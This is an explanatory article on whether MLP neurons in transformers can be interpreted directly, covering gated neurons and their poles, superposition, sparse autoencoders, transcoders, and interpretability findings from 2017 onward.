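# MLP neurons in transformers as directly interpretable units

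## What an MLP neuron is and how one is interpreted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Almost all current ones are transformers, and a large share of a transformer's computation takes place in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number for each piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, disagree about whether these neurons can be interpreted directly. Some think a person can find out what a neuron does by studying it on its own. Others think a neuron mixes too many unrelated things, and that a person can understand the layer only after a second network has re-described it.

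In 2025 and 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce, at the interpretability company Goodfire and in the Anthropic Fellows Program reported that many neurons can be interpreted and that these neurons affect what the model does. For years, most of the field had held that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted. Judging this dispute requires knowing what a neuron computes, which is more complicated in current models than the word "neuron" suggests.

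### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma 3 4B the list has 2,560 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 in that model). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it, so what travels up the stack is a running sum:

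stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

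Inside the MLP block, the model expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to it, and shrinks the result back to the original length with a matrix called the down projection. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 of them per layer. The dense models (those that use the whole MLP layer for every token) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) have from 6,144 per layer in Qwen 3 1.7B to 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B. A neuron's activation is its value on one token, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way.

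### Inside a gated neuron

In older transformers, a neuron compared its input with one direction and passed the result through a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its activation could only be zero or positive, so "the neuron fires" meant that the activation was positive. Most current models use a gated MLP instead. Llama, Qwen and OLMo use a common variant called SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a similar one. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron through three weight vectors, w_gate, w_up and w_out, which are fixed after training. If x is the residual stream after normalisation, the neuron works as follows.

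1. The gate value is the dot product g = w_gate · x. It is positive if x points along w_gate and negative if x points the other way.
2. The linear value is a second dot product, u = w_up · x.
3. The gate value goes through the function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).
4. The activation is the product a = SiLU(g) × u.
5. The neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream.

The neuron's output vector, w_out, is one column of the down projection. It is the same for every text, and only its multiplier a varies, in both size and sign.

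SiLU returns nearly g itself when g is large and positive, and nearly zero when g is very negative (about −0.0005 at g = −10). Between these extremes it dips slightly below zero, but never lower than about −0.28. A negative gate value therefore shuts the neuron off almost, but not quite, completely. Both g and u can be positive or negative, in any combination. If g = 2 and u = −3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × −3 = −5.28, and the neuron subtracts 5.28 times its output vector from the stream. If u stays at −3 but g changes to −2, SiLU(−2) is about −0.24, so the activation is about +0.72, and the neuron adds 0.72 times the same vector.

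| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | +5.28 | adds much of w_out |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts much of w_out |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 | subtracts a little of w_out |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | +0.72 | adds a little of w_out |

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) give an example in *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing gated neurons. The output vector of neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B lies close to the unembedding direction for the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the linear value negative, as in the (2, −3) example, so the neuron suppressed "again". The next word in the strongest of these cases was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". In only 17.34% of cases were both values negative, as in (−2, −3), so that the neuron promoted "again". The strongest of these cases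 often fell on the word "once", where "again" is a likely continuation. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern for the other two combinations. A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have shown cases where both values were positive, which had no obvious pattern, and missed the neuron's role in "once again".

Many researchers now treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because the two signs can go with different inputs and always have opposite effects. Each unit is called a pole, which *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines as "each sign of a neuron's activation". Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, and therefore 20,480 poles per layer. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both w_up and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

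Shabalin and Piotrowski give a reason to expect each pole to be simpler than the whole neuron. In the neurons they plotted, strong activations nearly always had a positive gate value g, while u was positive about as often as it was negative. When g is large, SiLU(g) is roughly g, so the activation is roughly g × u, and its gradient with respect to the input is roughly u × w_gate + g × w_up. If g and u are of similar size, this gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. So the positive pole fires for inputs that point along both weight vectors, and the negative pole fires for inputs that point along w_gate and against w_up. Each pole therefore has one input direction and one output direction. The argument covers only strong activations, so it leaves out the most readable behaviour of the "again" neuron, which occurs where the gate value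 is negative.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives evidence that the model uses the small values in that region, at least for some neurons, and that they are not just a side effect of choosing a smooth function. The study picked out a small set of neurons whose values before the nonlinearity depart strongly from a bell curve, and set only their negative values to zero (in gated models, the negative gate values). Performance on two tests of grammar fell sharply. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left performance on grammar largely intact, even when it damaged the model's general prediction of text equally. This control did more harm than the original intervention on non-grammatical benchmarks.

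The three weight vectors can also be compared with one another without running the model, as Gerstner and Schütze did for 12 models. If w_up and w_out point the same way, the neuron tends to strengthen a direction already present in the stream. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron tends to remove it. Strengthening dominated in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, while the later layers leaned towards removal. Many neurons also had w_gate and w_up vectors that were nearly at right angles but still seemed to represent the same concept, apparently detecting it twice. But weights alone can mislead. In the "again" neuron, w_gate and w_up are very similar, so g and u should usually have the same sign, but in practice they mostly did not.

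### Why the neurons are a natural place to look

Any vector can be written using many different sets of axes, and in theory there is no reason to prefer one set for the residual stream. If we rotated every vector in the stream and adjusted every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it to compensate, all the dot products and the model's predictions would stay the same. An MLP layer's output is added to this stream, so we have no more reason to expect its seventeenth coordinate to be meaningful than a random direction.

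The activations before the down projection are different, because SiLU and the multiplication by u act on each neuron separately. For example, SiLU turns the gate values (2, −2) of two neurons into (1.76, −0.24). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees, applying SiLU and rotating back gives (1.89, −1.89) instead, so the rotated network would compute something different. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as one where the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. One can still double a neuron's w_up and halve its w_out without affecting the model, so the raw size of an activation means little unless one knows the length of the output vector.

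The distinction between MLP activations and MLP outputs seems to have affected earlier comparisons. Arora and colleagues point out that prior work on circuits used MLP outputs as its "neuron" baseline. When they switched to activations on a subject-verb agreement task, they needed about one-hundredth as many units. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the residual stream's coordinates are less arbitrary than theory predicts. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A privileged basis encourages the network to represent a concept with one neuron, but other pressures may still lead it to spread the concept over several.

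### Four ways of studying a neuron

Most work starts from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the neuron's activation on every token and read the examples with the highest activations. For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze used about 20 million tokens and kept the 16 strongest examples for each combination of signs. Some neurons are easy to name from such examples. In Gemma 3 27B, neuron 7312 of layer 41 activates most strongly on "apologies", "apology" and "apologize".

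Readers of such lists tend to look at the words up to the point where the neuron fires, but the neuron's function may be to predict the word that comes next. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of the cases that didn't seem to fit, the next word was "boat", which an analysis tool had missed because it only examined the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 of layer 28 promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The machine-written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. A top-16 list also leaves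 out the weaker activations, which are far more numerous.

One can instead ask which tokens a neuron's output vector promotes. The simplest method multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For the apology neuron these include "apologize", "apology" and "apologies", which match the texts well. The tokens at the bottom of its list are fragments such as "érm" and "Pension", which suggests that the neuron has no meaningful opposite. Which end of the list to read depends on the sign of the activation. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector and promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

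This method treats the output vector as if it went straight to the prediction, which is nearly true in the last layer. An output vector from an early layer passes through dozens of other layers first, and its main effect may be to switch on later neurons. Shone and Dunlap therefore read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and propose a version that mostly discards them. The output vector contains no information about when the neuron fires, so none of these lenses can show that.

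Neither reading shows that the model depends on the neuron. Researchers test this by ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation and measuring how the model's predictions change. Setting the activation to zero is simplest but can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so Arora and colleagues mainly use the neuron's average over a dataset. Testing every neuron separately is slow, so many studies estimate the effects from gradients, which is called attribution. A large effect is good evidence that a neuron matters on the texts tested, but it doesn't show what the neuron represents. A small effect is harder to interpret. Shone and Dunlap find that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, so a neuron can contribute to recalling a fact even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

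Steering instead adds a neuron's output vector to the stream, whether or not the neuron would have fired. The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B once up and once down, and asked the model only one question, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model presented itself as someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it introduced itself as a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, since at the starting strength the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the stream typically is on that prompt. About a third of replies under strong pushes changed when only the batching of the computation changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared on a rerun.

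Steering with a neuron's output vector bypasses the gate, so it doesn't show in which contexts the model itself would use the vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", which is a fair summary of why interpreting one requires evidence about both when it activates and what its output does.

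### Polysemantic neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may serve one computation. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is one explanation of it. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others, including that concepts may be represented by directions at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons.

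If neurons are polysemantic, one response is to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a vector from inside the model using a small number of parts. It computes f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where x is now the vector to rebuild and f is much longer than x. Training pushes almost all entries of f to zero on any given token. Each entry has a direction, and the SAE approximates x as a sum of these directions, weighted by the entries. An entry and its direction together make up a learned feature. Researchers hope that learned features, unlike neurons, are monosemantic.

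A transcoder is structured much like an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer rather than only describe one point in it. The dictionaries are large. One set of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 features per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons, and about 47 features are active on a typical token in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. SAEs and transcoders both take computation to train, and both are approximations, so they always miss part of what the model does.

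### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers who disagree about whether neurons are interpretable are sometimes measuring different things. In the oldest sense, a neuron is interpretable if a person can look at it and name it. Anthropic's interpretability team published such a test of SoLU, a new activation function, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. In blinded experiments, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60% with SoLU. This kind of test measures how quickly a person forms a hypothesis, which may be wrong.

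A stricter test is whether a description predicts when the neuron fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original procedure, in which researchers showed GPT-4 passages that activate a neuron in GPT-2, had it write a short explanation, and then had it predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. The score is how closely the predicted activations match the real ones. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) later produced descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. For a neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" would include many cases where the neuron doesn't fire, and "stop after don't" would miss the cases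 with "won't". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that scoring by predicted activations is lenient towards descriptions that are too broad.

The remaining sense is causal, meaning that changing the neuron changes the model's output in a way that fits the description. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. The John neuron's description covers when it fires but omits the token it promotes. The "again" neuron's output vector is easy to name, but most of its activations are hard to connect with the word. Steering with neuron 271 has a dramatic effect on one question, but this doesn't show when the neuron fires in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues set similar tests. By their account, neurons would have been the wrong units if they rarely played an identifiable role, if no short description could unify the inputs that drive them to extreme values, or if descriptions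 were too loose to predict when and how strongly they fire.

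## The case for learned features instead of neurons

Before 2025, most of the field expected neurons to fail these tests. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". On this view, a network stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and unrelated patterns overlap in a single neuron, so researchers should look for the patterns instead.

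### A neuron for cats and cars

The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought that most of the network's neurons could be understood, and described some that detect curves or dog heads. The cat-and-car neuron was an exception, and it also responded to cat legs. To check whether cats and cars shared some subtle visual property, the team generated images designed to activate the neuron strongly. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that linked them.

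Neurons with several meanings make a network hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for up to 25 connections between concepts, and nobody can examine those connections separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a hint that the mixing is useful to the network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer there is no pure car detector, and the information about cars goes to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. So the network had already separated cars from other things before it mixed them with dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can still work out which one is there. (Cammarata has since reinterpreted these examples.)

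### The superposition argument

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed this suggestion into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. There are more concepts worth representing than there are neurons.
2. Most concepts are absent from most inputs.
3. If two concepts rarely occur together, it costs little to let their representations overlap.
4. Training therefore favours overlap, and many neurons end up responding to several unrelated concepts.

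To support the first two premises, they point out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Such a person presumably comes up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Information about them is still useful, but a neuron dedicated to it would almost never activate.

The third premise relies on two mathematical results. The first is that a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The second, from compressed sensing, is that a long list of numbers squeezed into a shorter one can often be recovered if nearly all the original numbers were zero, although this is normally impossible.

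The argument also assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction, and its strength as the distance along that direction. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a well-supported hypothesis. They found it harder to define a concept. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The first premise, that there are "more concepts than neurons", depends on how one counts concepts.

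### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to store three concepts, A, B and C, in a vector with only two entries. Each concept is either absent (0) or present (1). The model can give each one an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector is the sum of the arrows for the concepts that are present. To read a concept back, the model takes the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow, and then a ReLU turns negative results into zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, so if A is present, it interferes with B and C by lowering each of their readings by 0.5.

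| Concepts present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the ReLU removes all the interference and the model recovers the concept perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, so the output is the same as when none are.

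Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the concepts occur together. With error measured as the sum of squared differences, the triangle's error is 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The model could instead give A and B an entry each and ignore C. The error is then 1 whenever C is present, so the average error is p. At p = 0.01, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, and the average error from ignoring C is about 66 times as large.

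A compromise is to give A its own entry and have B and C share the other with opposite signs. This fails only when B and C are both present, and its average error is 2p². Of these three arrangements, the triangle is best when p is below 1/3, the compromise is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and ignoring C is best above 1/2.

Elhage and colleagues found similar abrupt switches in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions, however rare the concepts were.

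### From overlapping directions to mixed neurons

The two entries in the triangle example are arbitrary, because rotating the whole triangle leaves every dot product unchanged. After a rotation of 30 degrees, A is (0.87, 0.5), B is (−0.87, 0.5) and C is (0, −1). Someone who studied only the second entry would see it rise equally for A and B, even though A and B may be unrelated. Splitting the entry into a positive and a negative pole would separate C from the others, but A and B would still share a pole.

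An MLP layer, by contrast, has a privileged basis, which favours one neuron per concept. Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ten concepts and five neurons, also applying a ReLU to the stored vector. When the concepts were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As the concepts became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks had both kinds.

They also tested whether a network can compute with overlapping concepts as well as store them, by training it to output the absolute value of each input. This takes two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs without sharing. When they gave a 40-neuron network 100 inputs that were rarely non-zero, it represented more inputs than it had neurons by using the same neurons for several inputs.

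Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the main concept, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of concepts. Researchers had already reported this pattern in language models. If it is common, lists of top activations make neurons look more specific to one concept than they are.

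Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but their theory does make predictions, such as less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many MLP blocks. These models can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so there is less need for features to share neurons.

Experiments by Elhage and colleagues also suggest why neurons might look clean in a study of one task. The networks tended to put concepts that often occur together at nearly right angles to one another, even when concepts overlapped heavily across the network as a whole. A researcher who looked only at a narrow set of inputs could therefore find little sign of superposition. Elhage and colleagues argued that such a narrow study isn't enough for safety. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, researchers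 would want to go through all of its concepts and cover every kind of input, including unusual ones.

### An attempt to train cleaner neurons

If neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, one could try to train models that have less of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Softmax Linear Units*, published a few months before the toy models. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a share that depends on how large it is relative to the others:

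SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The shares add up to 1, and the largest values get most of the total. A concept represented by one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while a concept spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The superposition argument implies such a loss, because removing the overlap should leave the model room for fewer concepts. The team then followed SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size. Performance returned to normal, and in models of up to 40 layers, people could still quickly interpret 60% of the neurons, up from 35%.

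However, LayerNorm also undoes the shrinking. If a whole vector is small because its content was spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again, so spread-out concepts can get through in the small activations. To check this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The test was informal, and the author knew which examples were which. The team thought that the loss and recovery of performance was the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations, "albeit circumstantial". But LayerNorm may have helped for more ordinary reasons, such as making training more stable, which was why the team had added it.

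The human ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages per neuron, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In the largest model, with 64 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons marked interpretable only from 33% to 42%. The team later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to many things when it fires weakly. Still, about a third of the neurons in ordinary models passed, which is a large share if neurons are the wrong units.

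### Concepts that no neuron matches

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, left the model unchanged and looked for better units inside it. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 learned features, and most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

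A learned feature for Arabic script is the clearest example in *Towards Monosemanticity* of something that a study of neurons would miss. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of languages other than English. This fits the superposition argument, since a text is rarely in two languages at once and so languages can share neurons with little interference. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

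The team chose this feature partly because it was easy to test, so they also compared typical features with typical neurons. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random selection without knowing which were which. To avoid the problem with the SoLU ratings, he looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

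Features also scored significantly higher than neurons in an automated test in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the descriptions and predicted activations from them. In another test, Claude judged from a description whether a unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The features also captured much of what the layer does. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer normally provides. One of the largest dictionaries kept 94.5%. To check that the features weren't simply patterns in the text, the team trained an SAE on a model with randomly shuffled weights. Apart from features for single tokens, they could make little sense of the results.

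This is strong evidence about one small model, but its implications for large ones are less clear. Training a model to predict all kinds of text with only 512 neurons strongly favors using each neuron for several features, while Gemma 3 4B has 20 times as many neurons in every layer. The small model's neurons were also of the older kind, whose activation can't be negative, so the comparison doesn't show how interpretable the separate poles of gated neurons are.

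In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied models with more layers, but mostly looked at the residual stream. On the same kind of automated test, learned features scored far higher than the stream's coordinates in early layers, but barely higher in the last layer. The coordinates are a weak baseline, because the team found them no more interpretable than random directions.

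In the MLP layers, where the neurons are, many learned features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to score. The reconstructions also lost information. Replacing the residual stream in one layer of a small model with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

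Even so, these two papers did much to establish the view that learned features are better units than neurons. A year later, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cited both for the claim that SAE features are "potentially more monosemantic than neurons" and produced descriptions of features in several models.

### Tracing circuits through features

A list of concepts doesn't explain how a model computes one concept from another, and SAEs are awkward for studying this. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (NeurIPS 2024) that a learned feature usually involves a very large number of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in its input. Researchers can measure how one SAE feature affects another across an MLP layer on a particular text, but the result may be different on the next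 text. For example, a feature for Polish surnames might activate a later feature in one sentence, but English surnames might activate that later feature too.

Transcoders avoid this because they replace the MLP layer. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is:

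contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed by the weights. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those. They can also learn about a feature without looking at any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

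This is an advantage over SAEs, but not in itself over neurons. A transcoder is a wide MLP, so the same formula works for ordinary neurons without gates, with their output and input weights in place of the decoder and encoder vectors. (A gated neuron has two input vectors, so its formula is more complicated.) If transcoders are better than neurons for tracing circuits, it must be because fewer of their units are active at a time or because each unit is easier to understand. In a blinded comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. This suggests that transcoder features are about as clear as SAE features, but the comparison didn't include neurons.

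### Why superposition and polysemanticity are different claims

Polysemantic neurons and superposition can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Superposition only requires a space to hold more concepts than it has dimensions, so it can also occur in the residual stream.

Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model always guesses between two tokens.

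The team met the same problem in practice. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable, so they gave up on changing the architecture and turned to SAEs. The result also makes polysemantic neurons weaker evidence of superposition, because some models would have them even without it.

Even if every neuron in Gemma 3 4B were perfectly monosemantic and added a different concept to the residual stream, many of their output vectors would have to overlap. The model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, which makes 348,160 output vectors, or 136 for each of the stream's 2,560 dimensions. At most 2,560 of these vectors could be at right angles to one another. In practice many neurons may represent similar concepts, which would lower the number of different concepts, but even one layer has four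 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

So clean neurons can coexist with superposition in the residual stream, and if they represented enough different concepts, they would guarantee it. Each neuron would then have to pick out its own concept from the stream and use its nonlinearity to filter out interference from the others, much as the ReLU does in the triangle example. The main result of Cunningham and colleagues would also stand, since it concerns the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead.

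## Interpretable neurons reported before 2025

While some researchers were building the case for learned features, others kept finding single neurons that a person could understand. Between 2017 and 2024 they described neurons for sentiment, particular words, French text and token position. Nearly all of this work used models without gated MLPs, so strong activations were almost always positive and researchers had only one sign to interpret for each neuron.

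### A neuron for sentiment

The best-known early example is the sentiment neuron, which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly one character. The model was a recurrent network, not a transformer, and its memory was a list of 4,096 numbers that it updated after every byte. The sentiment neuron is one entry in that list, not an MLP neuron.

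The team then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the 4,096 numbers, and found that it relied heavily on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit's value at 1 also made the model write positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write negative ones, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences.

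Radford and colleagues didn't know why one unit held nearly all of the model's information about sentiment. They suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting a review, and that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage concepts to line up with single units. The second suggestion is the privileged-basis argument. If the first is right, a model trained on all kinds of text is less likely to have a unit devoted to sentiment. They also didn't try to interpret the other 4,095 units.

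### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a general account of what MLP neurons do in transformers. In an MLP without gates, each neuron has one input vector, which they call its key, and one output vector, which they call its value. The layer computes:

layer output = sum over all neurons of f(key · x) × value

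Here x is the layer's input and f is the nonlinearity. The layer therefore works somewhat like a lookup table that returns a blend of many entries. This only restates the formula. It would take evidence to show that each key matches a recognisable pattern in the text and that its value predicts what tends to follow that pattern.

To test the first claim, the team randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned meaning,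 such as being about TV shows.

The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, but some of these patterns were closely related, so the neurons may be less polysemantic than that number suggests. For example, one neuron's two patterns were texts that end in the word "press" and texts about the press or news. However, the neurons may also be harder to interpret than these results suggest, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 examples, and the students saw only the strongest activations, where neurons tend to look easiest to interpret.

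The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the neuron's strongest example. They almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still excludes most neurons. Hundreds of neurons were also active together on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any neuron in it.

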